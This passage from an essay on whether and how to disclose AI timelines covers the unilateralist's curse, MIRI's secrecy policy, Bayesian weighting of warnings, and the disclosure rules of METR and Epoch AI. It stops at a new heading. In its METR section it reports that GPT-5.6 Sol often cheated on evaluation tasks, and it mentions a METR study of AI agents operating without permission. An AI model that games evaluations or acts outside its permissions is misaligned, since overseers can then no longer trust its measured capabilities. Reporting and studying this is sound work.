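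Publishing a timeline is partly reversible, because the forecast goes out of date and its authors can revise it. But investors who have paid for a data centre won't get their money back when a forecaster changes a median estimate, and Krishnan's anger about *AI 2027* suggests that readers can remember the original date for a long time. Staying silent is easier to reverse, since a group can always publish next month, but a warning about 2027 is useless if the group holds it back until 2028.

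*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that acting long before anyone else is evidence of acting too early. A forecaster in that position may be wise to wait a few weeks and ask other groups why they haven't published the same thing.

The assumption of independent errors fits AI forecasting badly because forecasters read the same reports and often each other's drafts. The AI Futures Project's latest timeline, for example, relied heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If half the variance in each group's error comes from a source all four groups share, the chance that at least one publishes a result with a value of −1 falls from 50% to about 37%. If their errors are identical, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single group.

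Errors that groups share weaken both the unilateralist's curse and its remedies. Consulting other groups can't correct a mistake that every group makes. For example, people who work on AI safety talk mostly to each other, so they might all underestimate how much their charts excite investors. A unanimous vote would then make them more confident without correcting the error.

Many groups can also derive the same trend from public data. Anyone can draw a line through METR's published time horizons, and Epoch AI recovered the Chinchilla data from a chart. This makes *N* large, so one group's restraint may achieve as little as Rotblat's did in 1939.

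Any one publication matters less when other groups would soon publish the same finding. Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication's effect by asking what readers would have learned without it. If another group would have released a trend three months later, publishing it today changes only what people know during those three months, for better or worse.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that easily discovered information is fairly safe to share if the only people who might misuse it are a few experts who could discover it themselves. Sharing it can be risky if many less capable people might misuse it. That makes a chart of public data riskier when it reaches investors than when it reaches frontier labs, which could draw it themselves.

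When people derive a result from available material, the number who can release it also grows. In the late 1970s, the few governments thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked had all kept it secret. The staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979 because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of one group overriding the judgement of several others, though they think it may be too soon to say whether the decision was wrong.

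### Ajeya Cotra's survey

The best-documented attempt to check for the curse before funding work on AI capabilities took place in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to measure and forecast what language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed this harm. The work could convince people that powerful AI was near, if that was true, and make it possible to require stronger precautions as models became more capable.

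Cotra asked for views on the project from 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. She wanted to know whether most informed people who shared this concern would want to stop the project. Of the 30 who replied, 11 gave a positive considered view, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and none chose the most negative answer.

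Their first instincts were less favourable. Only 16 liked the idea immediately, and 11 were torn. So at least nine of the 25 supporters did not immediately like the idea, which suggests they found the question difficult.

Some of the support was also qualified. Habryka leaned positive but thought it would be bad to fund something like a $5 million training run that taught frontier models to play many different games. Jonathan Uesato, another respondent, was more confident about testing for dangerous capabilities than about measuring real-world usefulness, because such tests were less likely to advance AI in general. Kokotajlo was positive about the project but thought there was a roughly 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

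A commenter argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself and told them at the start that she wanted to launch the project. The survey wasn't anonymous, so respondents who might one day need a grant had a reason not to object. Cotra was also married to Christiano, a respondent whose organisation did similar work, so she barred its evaluation team from applying.

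These are real flaws, but they probably didn't reverse the result. At least 15 of the 25 supporters would have to have been privately opposed for most of those who replied to be against the project. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, the 25 supporters would still be a majority of all 47 people.

The choice of respondents is a bigger weakness. Cotra tried to include different schools of thought and asked who she had missed, but all the respondents came from one small community and read the same summary of the arguments. Of the 30, 25 rated their views as fairly or very independent, but they could still share errors. The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't an outlier among people concerned about existential risk, but much weaker evidence that those people were right.

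It also covered a funding programme rather than particular publications, so a forecaster can't infer from it that these people would approve of publishing a particular timeline. Most of them have since seen three years of evidence about how investors and governments respond.

### Whether acting alone is usually good

Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that people who defied the consensus have done the world much good. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. People already have strong reasons to conform, such as loyalty to friends and fear of losing their funding. Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would hold back progress, and that anyone who opposes an action should name the specific harm it would do.

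Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support Hornbein. In 2013 they admitted that their principle seemed, embarrassingly, to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They add that the curse might have been useful in the past because it counteracted too much deference to authority, but that science now rewards originality, so this correction may no longer be necessary.

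AI forecasters seem to face incentives closer to those of modern scientists, who are rewarded for publishing, than to those of Galileo, who was punished for it. A striking timeline can bring its author a large audience, while a group that decides not to publish one gets no credit. Employees of AI labs are an exception, since they may lose their jobs if they reveal what they know.

A reply to Hornbein points out that the curse applies only to people who share the same goals. Galileo and the Church had different values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Excluding such cases removes some of the best counterexamples, but it also limits what the curse can explain. The former Epoch AI researchers who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, welcomed a future that many of their critics feared, so allowing for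 random errors in judgment wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

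A forecast doesn't go through anything like a drug trial after publication. Critics may find mistakes in its numbers, but nobody decides whether investors should be allowed to see it. The nearest equivalent is regulation of the labs. If a government could reliably stop a lab from training a dangerous model, it would matter much less whether a forecast had encouraged the lab to try. Forecasters therefore have more reason to worry about the unilateralist's curse while such regulation is weak.

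### When one person can block publication

The same mathematics applies in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In such cases the most pessimistic member decides, so the group will reject too many good proposals.

*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies this to publishing. Suppose five reviewers read every forecast before publication, and any one of them can block it. If a forecast has a value of 1 and the reviewers make the same errors as the groups in the original model, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. A majority vote would block it only 3% of the time, and would also approve a forecast with a value of −1 only 3% of the time. A rule that lets staff object to a publication,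 such as Epoch AI's, is therefore safer if an objection leads to a wider discussion than if it automatically stops the work.

Davis suspects that people sometimes invoke the curse to protect an interest group's power. He suggests that reader votes, like those on LessWrong, could be enough to suppress a harmful post. That might work for a misleading forecast that needs time to spread, but not for a private address or a dangerous method, which can do harm before anyone votes.

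Too much caution can also leave an error uncorrected. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes how researchers in 2013 reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. The researchers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, which limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. A forecaster who keeps an alarming timeline private similarly misses criticism that might show the timeline is wrong.

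## Warnings whose reasons are withheld

A forecaster can also publish an alarming timeline and keep the argument for it private. Suppose a researcher thinks powerful AI is near because two known techniques would work unusually well together. Publishing that argument might prompt someone to combine them. Publishing only the date gives builders much less to work with, but readers can't judge the argument and have to decide how far to trust the researcher.

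### MIRI's policy and similar cases

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

MIRI was looking for a theory to help solve the alignment problem, and Soares thought it very hard to predict whether such a theory would also make AI more powerful. It might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, or it might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares also reported that researchers avoided large areas of thought when they expected to publish. They thought more freely in closed retreats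 because they could have an idea first and judge its danger later.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, would deprive people elsewhere of its insights, and would be a burden in itself. In 2020, MIRI announced that the research had largely failed. Outsiders could hardly have judged its prospects in 2018, because Soares had described it only in general terms. MIRI still looks for donors who don't need an exhaustive justification of every project, though *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* attributes this mainly to a wish for flexibility.

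Soares wrote that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that the danger of leaking a useful theory mattered less if AI was close, because the theory would have little time to influence AI's development. He didn't claim to have secret evidence that AI was near. A researcher with a secret argument for a short timeline would have to justify the secrecy differently, on the grounds that the argument itself points to a shortcut to AI.

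Some public statements rely on that justification. *AGI in sight*, a 2023 essay that described AI companies as racing towards AGI, invited readers who thought major obstacles remained to say so, but asked them not to name the obstacles. The same essay says that no one knows how to predict AI's capabilities, which is a good reason to want such objections in full. In a forum discussion, one safety researcher described routinely withholding any promising idea that builders would have to discover anyway to reach AGI. The researcher reasoned that if the idea was right, someone else would eventually publish it, and the researcher could then discuss it freely. The researcher also admitted to never knowing whether these decisions were correct.

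### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, attacked such warnings in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. It begins with an unnamed organisation that claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that it was keeping many of its reasons secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

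Taylor argued that money and social pressure push forecasts towards early dates. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project attracted enormous European funding and was widely considered a failure by 2013. In the 1980s, a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers alarmed Americans into funding their own, and some American scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get that money. Taylor thought most of the distortion came from motivated reasoning rather than conscious lying. She accepted that some technical details should stay secret, but did not accept secrecy for general arguments about strategy.

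Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that "scam" was the wrong word for unconscious bias, and that someone could write an equally convincing essay accusing almost any opinion of bias. Another commenter pointed out that prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had said AGI was far away, and that many in the field feared losing their funding if the hype collapsed. Vaniver, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, compared the subject to nuclear weapons, saying physicists had good reasons not to discuss openly whether a bomb was possible. Vaniver added that private discussion could still catch some mistakes.

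The most useful reply accepted that some arguments were dangerous to publish, and then set out what the lack of good public discussion costs:

1. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about how AI will develop, and so do less relevant work.
2. People waste effort by working out the same arguments separately and guessing whom to trust.
3. Common knowledge, and the coordination that depends on it, becomes harder to build.
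4. Outsiders, including other AI researchers, take the field less seriously.

The commenter also noted that predictions about AI are usually wrong, and that a wrong argument gives builders little help. This is a good reply to someone who fears revealing a method, but a weaker one to someone who fears exciting investors, because a persuasive argument can excite investors even if it is wrong.

AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than Taylor expected, and a commenter who had shared some of her doubts about timelines wrote six years later that AI's promoters had been "straightforwardly directionally correct". But this doesn't show that the secret reasons were good, since anyone could have reached a similar conclusion from the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020. Taylor identified real incentives to exaggerate, but those incentives don't show that the promoters' claims were false.

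### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a warning is worth. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the claim is true ÷ chance of the warning if it is false).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that powerful AI will arrive within five years. If a warning without stated reasons is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, hearing it raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. An argument that readers can check deserves more weight if it survives checking. If such an argument is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the odds to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

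Incentives change the ratio by changing how often people warn when there is no danger. If a researcher would warn 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 2. If the prospect of funding raises the second figure to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.33, and the listener should move only from 10% to 13%. A warning from someone who has a lot to lose is stronger evidence. If an employee who risks dismissal would speak out 30% of the time when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the ratio is 6, and the listener should move from 10% to 40%.

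Selection matters because alarming statements spread further than calm ones. Suppose each of 20 researchers independently has a 20% chance of issuing a warning if a claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A warning from one researcher chosen at random is then twice as likely if the claim is true. But hearing only that at least one of the 20 has issued a warning tells a listener very little, since the chance of this is 99% if the claim is true and 88% if it is false. A listener who initially gave the claim a 10% probability should raise it to about 11%. Learning that exactly four had warned and 16 had not would justify raising it to about 21%.

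Public debate can also leave out good arguments for short timelines. Vaniver observed that people who find such arguments convincing may keep quiet about them, while people who find them weak are free to say so. Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments had merit. This is a reason to discount public scepticism a little as well.

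When several people give the same warning, the listener also can't tell whether the warnings are independent without knowing something about their reasons. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4, which raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 31%. If both people are relying on the same secret, the second warning adds nothing and the estimate rises only to 18%.

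A track record helps to show whether the forecaster giving a warning is careful or alarmist. Suppose both kinds warn 80% of the time when a claim is true, but when it is false, careful forecasters warn 8% of the time and alarmists still warn 80% of the time. A listener who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, and thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be either kind, should raise that chance to 17% after a warning. If past forecasts make the listener 90% sure that the forecaster is careful, the warning should raise it to 37%. Forecasts about powerful AI take years to resolve, so the best available record often consists of shorter-term predictions about tests or spending.

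A warning can justify action even if it raises the estimated probability of a threat only slightly. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, puts the chance that quantum computers able to break current encryption could exist within years above 10% but no higher than 50%, and considers that enough to decide what people responsible for security should do. If a precaution is worth taking once the probability reaches 15%, a warning that moves officials from 10% to 18% should change their decision, even though they would still think the warning is more likely to be wrong than right.

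### Dated commitments

A researcher can prove that a secret document existed by a certain date by publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. If the hash function is good, nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash or find a different text with the same hash. When the researcher later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

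Anthropic used this method in its April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it found had no fix yet, so the researchers withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, and promised to release each document within 135 days of notifying the software's maker.

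Carlini and colleagues explain that a hash proves nothing about what a file contains, and that their files "could be empty". Until Anthropic releases the files, readers know only that it will look dishonest if it doesn't. That still gives readers some reason to believe the promise, because a company with a reputation to protect is less likely to make one falsely.

A commitment would stop a forecaster from later rewriting the argument behind an AI timeline. But it wouldn't show that the argument was sound, and a dishonest forecaster could seal ten documents predicting ten different years and later open only the correct one. To prevent this, forecasters would have to list all their commitments in one place and promise to open every one. It is also hard to decide when to open them. A software flaw becomes safe to discuss once users have installed the fix, but an argument about how to build AGI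 might stay dangerous until somebody has built it, when the warning would be too late.

### Proofs that keep the method secret

In March 2026, Google researchers announced that a future quantum computer could break the encryption protecting most cryptocurrencies with about one-twentieth as many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, as previously estimated (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). They worried that publishing the method would help attackers, but also that an unsupported estimate could damage public confidence in the currencies, which is part of what gives them value.

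They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people verify a statement without learning the secret behind it. Google wrote a program that tested the secret circuit (the sequence of quantum operations) on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it used. The proof showed that the program had run on some circuit and that the circuit had passed. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, on an encryption mailing list, Ivezic (2026) called this arguably stronger than traditional peer review for this type of claim. Symbolic Software (2026) considered it a reasonable approach in principle to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

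Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the security company had exploited bugs in Google's program to produce a valid proof of an impossibly good result. The forged proof reported no Toffoli gates, an especially resource-intensive quantum operation, for a circuit that used almost six million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but the episode shows that such a proof is only as reliable as the program behind it. The program also tested just one step of the attack, so Google's estimate that the whole attack would take minutes still depended on assumptions about future hardware.

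The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out a circuit that needs similar resources by combining ideas from papers that Gidney and his colleagues had already published. Gidney, who had found Google's method, now thinks he and his colleagues should have published it. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find one, and that criminals can learn from the announcement whom to threaten. The first two reasons are the attention hazard and the demonstration effect, and they apply to anyone who announces a secret argument about AI.

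This method would rarely work for timelines anyway. A program can check whether a circuit gives the right answers, but nobody has written one that can check whether an argument for AGI by 2028 is sound. A lab could perhaps prove that a secret model got a certain score on a fixed test, but readers would still have to decide what the score implied about the future.

### Bets

Someone who bets on a warning loses money if it turns out to be false. A person who risks $100 to win $300 should expect to profit only if the chance of winning is above 25%, so accepting the bet is evidence that they think the chance is at least that high. But the bet doesn't reveal their reasons, and it isn't strong evidence of sincerity if the stake is small compared with the funding or fame that the warning might bring.

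Bets on catastrophe are also difficult because the winner may not survive to collect. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This was effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone willing to borrow at that rate could take the bet without believing in the catastrophe.

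Bets on nearer events, such as a test score next year, are easier to settle and can build a track record. The results of large bets also depend on things other than the forecast. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund bet on rapid AI progress, but it lost most of its value in July because it had borrowed heavily, even though AI was still advancing quickly.

### Review by someone both sides trust

Taylor also suggested that if Alice can't tell Bob her reasons, she could tell Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous and convincing the reasons are. Suppose Carol would endorse a true warning 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Her endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Combined with the original ratio of 2, it raises Bob's probability that the warning is true from 10% to 47%, nearly as much as an argument he could check himself would. But if Carol shares Alice's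 assumptions and would endorse 60% of false warnings, Bob's probability should rise only to 23%.

Bob therefore needs to know how often Carol disagrees with people like Alice. He also shouldn't count Alice's colleagues as reviewers unless they have seen the evidence. In a later account of working at MIRI, Taylor recalled that managers told researchers not even to ask each other about their projects. Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, though he felt she had misunderstood him on several other matters. If staff can't see each other's work, support from many of them adds little to a warning's credibility.

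Recent warnings from AI companies have come with outside review of varying strength. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors examine 198 of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had reported, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, but Anthropic chose and paid the contractors. AISI tested the same model separately and found it was the first model to break into one of the institute's simulated networks. That supported Anthropic's general warning without revealing any unpatched flaws.

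METR played Carol's part in its assessment of Anthropic, and its estimate deserves more trust than the company's word alone would. But the redactions prevent readers from following how METR got from the evidence to the estimate, and a reviewer who depends on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it.

### The conclusion and the kind of evidence

The easiest remedy is to publish the forecast and say what kind of evidence supports it. The commenter who listed the drawbacks of secrecy proposed that forecasters give their full probabilities, say roughly how much these depend on private technical arguments, and publish the rest of their reasoning.

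For example, a forecaster could put the chance of powerful AI by 2030 at 25% and add that public evidence alone would justify 10%. The private evidence has moved the odds from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who trusts that evidence less and gives it a ratio of 1.5 would get 14%. Stating both percentages lets readers discount the private evidence without discarding the rest of the forecast, though it doesn't prove that the private evidence is any good. It also helps readers notice when two forecasters may be relying on the same secret.

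Amodei gave faster progress inside Anthropic as one reason for changing his mind. Readers know that this evidence is internal and recent, but not how much weight he gave it. OpenAI went further by publishing its loss figures, although outsiders can't repeat the measurements because they were made on its private code.

Companies can sometimes publish their findings in full. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks on encryption methods, which researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the model's earlier discoveries had stayed secret. But neither attack threatened any system in use, so withholding the details would have protected nobody, and publishing them let other cryptographers check the attacks.

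A partial explanation can mislead. Vaniver worried that someone who has five reasons for secrecy and can safely state three will lead readers to think those three are the only ones. Readers may also imagine better reasons than exist. Vaniver's example was the American Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with claimed savings that were plainly unrealistic. Soviet officials assumed the Americans had a secret use for it, and built their own shuttle to be ready when they discovered that use.

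## How forecasting and trend-research groups decide what to disclose

METR has the most detailed public rules on disclosure of any group in this field, but they mostly protect AI companies' secrets. Epoch AI once described a procedure for catching harmful publications, but it is unclear whether the group still uses it. The AI Futures Project, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, don't appear to have published any rule about forecasts that might speed up AI.

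| Group | Who decides | What it holds back | Who sees more than the public | Is the rule public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Staff, then trusted partners if staff can't agree (2022 procedure) | Work whose harms seem to outweigh its benefits | Selected recipients, and paying clients | Sevilla described it on a forum in 2022, but its current status is unclear |
| METR | METR, though companies control their own confidential information | Company secrets and some results from unreleased models | Staff on the project and the company concerned | Largely |
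| AI Futures Project | Apparently the authors | No stated category | People who comment on drafts | None apparent |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Apparently the researchers | No stated category | Participants and research partners | None apparent |
| Metaculus | Moderators approve questions, and users choose what to predict | Questions that break its guidelines | Clients with private projects | Yes for questions, but none apparent on speeding up AI |
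| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The institute, which is part of the government | Test methods, and proprietary or security-sensitive results | Developers and other officials | In outline |
| Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft | Cotra | Nothing, but she asked readers not to spread it widely | Nobody | Yes, she posted the request with the draft |

### Epoch AI's right to object

Soon after Epoch AI's launch in 2022, a reader asked Jaime Sevilla how the group chose and presented its projects. The Economist had featured Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale", and the reader worried that such coverage would make people more eager to build larger models.

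Sevilla replied that any staff member could object when colleagues announced plans to publish something. The staff would then discuss it, and would not publish if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit. If they couldn't agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. Epoch AI also shared some unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

Sevilla recalled three long discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. On at least three other occasions, Epoch AI had dropped a project or edited information out of an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic. So most of the caution seems to have come before anyone made a formal objection. He thought his colleagues were good at noticing when something might be controversial or could be presented less conspicuously.

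An objection leads to a discussion, not a veto, so the procedure is a reasonable guard against the unilateralist's curse, though a weaker one against mistakes that Epoch AI and its partners share. Sevilla didn't name the trusted partners, but Epoch AI worked closely at the time with Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, which probably shared many of its assumptions about AI.

It is unclear whether Epoch AI has kept the procedure. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), in which Sevilla explains at length how the group sets its priorities, doesn't mention it. Neither does the group's *Funders* page, which has entries up to October 2026 and covers partnerships and editorial independence, or its *For press* page, which describes the group as neutral and opposed to taking positions on policy.

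Even if Epoch AI still uses the procedure, it would now find it harder to apply to the risk of speeding up AI. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that the staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral" on the question. He wrote that it would continue to take on projects that sped up or slowed down AI if their main purpose was to improve public understanding. Staff can't easily weigh the harm of faster AI if their organisation takes no view on whether faster AI is harmful. They could still object to a publication that might help someone build a weapon, since nobody on either side wants that.

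Most of Epoch AI's current rules concern money and access. It prefers projects it can release publicly, but makes exceptions for work such as advising governments on sensitive topics. In its work for the charity Sentinel Bio, Epoch AI answered the client's strategic questions about biological AI models in a short private report and published the data it had collected. This arrangement protects the client's plans but isn't designed to keep hazardous data from the public.

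Some of Epoch AI's clients are investors. It lists consultations for a division of the hedge fund Bridgewater and research on trends in reinforcement learning for Sequoia Capital Global Equities. If investors learn the most from outside analysis, a private briefing could influence spending on AI as much as a public chart, without informing legislators. A disclosure policy that covers only publications would miss this. Epoch AI asks whether its partners will make important decisions about AI, but it counts that as a reason to work with them.

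Sevilla also worried that if Epoch AI tested models for companies before release, confidentiality agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. METR accepted such agreements and experienced their drawbacks.

### What METR leaves out

METR's stated mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about AI's capabilities and risks, so its default on disclosure is close to the opposite of MIRI's. It has also become more open about its own tests. In 2023, its predecessor left transcripts and details of its test agents out of a report on GPT-4 and Claude, and Christiano considered this omission too cautious. METR now publishes many transcripts.

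Most of the information METR withholds belongs to AI companies. They give METR access to unreleased models, and some tell it how they trained them or when they plan to release them. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Within METR, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know what it can do and who made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to each other.

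Some of the rules are meant to stop staff from revealing information by accident. Staff should avoid confirming that they don't have access to a model, because listeners could work out by elimination which models they do have. They may compare two companies' models using published METR results, but METR asks them not to remark informally that no lab can do anything close to a particular task. METR also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets if they may have inside knowledge, a rare example of a rule that treats a forecast itself as a possible leak. A METR researcher who suddenly raised the probability of a breakthrough this year could reveal a confidential test result without describing it.

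These rules work only if METR keeps the information secure. In August, METR (2026) reported that data from private models had accidentally ended up in a database that outsiders could reach by exploiting a bug. An independent researcher told METR about the bug. Hackers had been probing METR's systems in the same period, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken any private data.

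The companies' influence over METR's reports has varied. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms in November 2025.

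OpenAI's redactions in an earlier case appear to have been modest. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers can't verify that, but they can see from the list what kind of material is missing.

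METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside four companies might operate without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets could appear in public. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week early but had no right to approve.

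Any of the companies could also have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public that it had. They could redact or anonymise what they shared, and METR announced a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with them had influenced these choices.

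Avoiding comparisons could have a benefit that METR didn't mention if, as the race models predict, a visibly close rival can make a developer less careful. But it also makes it harder for the public to pressure the least careful company, and readers can't tell whether METR avoided comparisons to protect the public or to keep its access.

Redactions also vary widely in importance. In the pilot, METR stated that it had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. Anthropic's redactions to the later assessment removed much more. In another review, Anthropic told METR how much its effective computing power had grown from one model to the next, but did not publish the figure. Epoch AI tries to estimate this kind of trend data from outside. METR could use the figure to check Anthropic's claim that a new model was a continuation of earlier ones, without rivals learning anything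 about Anthropic's spending.

### Awkward results and their headlines

A group can publish a result in full and still direct attention away from it. METR faced this choice in 2025, when its randomised trial found that experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools, though they had expected to work faster. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI was useless, especially since many of its staff thought AI was advancing quickly and that the world was unprepared.

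METR considered a chart title that stressed how much developers overestimated the help they got from AI. That finding had stronger statistical support than the finding that AI slowed them down, and it seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. METR still put the slowdown in the title, with as much context as would fit, because it was a real result and because METR's own beliefs about AI might be wrong. METR had also learned from seeing people apply its time horizons to all kinds of work.

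In 2022, Epoch AI preferred less conspicuous framing. Toning down a chart may prevent some harm if the author is right about how readers will respond, but a forecaster who expects rapid progress could use the same reasoning to play down evidence against it. METR says it generally puts accuracy ahead of influence, which makes its published results more useful to people who don't share its worries.

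This preference was harder to follow in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, because the model often cheated. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Publishing only the last figure would have made AI look more than 20 times as capable as publishing only the first. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. It also said it did not think the model was significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

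### Forecasting groups without a visible rule

More than 100 people commented on *AI 2027* before the AI Futures Project published it, so the group had many chances to hear objections. The group also invented a leading AI company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. This limited what the scenario could reveal about any particular company, but the scenario still described in detail how AI might automate its own development. The group evidently thought readers needed this detail to take the scenario seriously. It doesn't seem to have published a rule for judging whether the detail would also help developers.

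The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports the combined forecasts of groups of experts. Combining forecasts protects individual participants and tends to cancel out some of their errors, but it does little to reduce an information hazard. If the median expert thinks that a certain AI capability would make an epidemic five times as likely, an attacker can use that estimate without knowing who the experts were. The institute's choice of questions, and above all how specific they are, therefore affects the hazard more than how it combines the answers.

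Metaculus has a similar problem, because merely asking a question can do harm. Its moderators review questions before they open, and its guidelines have long protected the privacy of people who aren't public figures and discouraged questions about when a named person will die. The guidelines don't appear to cover the possibility that a question about AGI might attract investment, and AGI questions have been among the site's best known for years.

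Metaculus also has little control over what its forecasters know. Someone at a frontier lab can enter a probability based on a secret experiment, and the site can't detect this. The problem can probably be addressed only where the information originates, as METR does by warning its staff.

### Cotra's request in 2020

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. The draft estimated how much computing power training such a system would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and put the median date at about 2050. Anyone could read it, but Cotra asked people not to share it widely in a superficial way, for example by posting only the main charts on social media.

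Cotra said she made the request because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, the numbers were still changing, and there might be errors. These reasons had more to do with accuracy than with information hazards such as exciting investors.

The arrangement was a mild form of tiered disclosure. Researchers could examine the whole argument, while people unlikely to read a long technical draft were less likely to come across its headline date. Critics could find mistakes before the forecast became famous, which they couldn't have done if Cotra had kept it private. But the request depended entirely on readers' goodwill, which is acceptable when the worst a careless reader can do is post a chart. It could also only delay wider attention. Within about a year, Open Philanthropy's co-founder was explaining the method to a general audience, and the report became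 one of the most influential AI forecasts of its time.

### What AI safety institutes hold back

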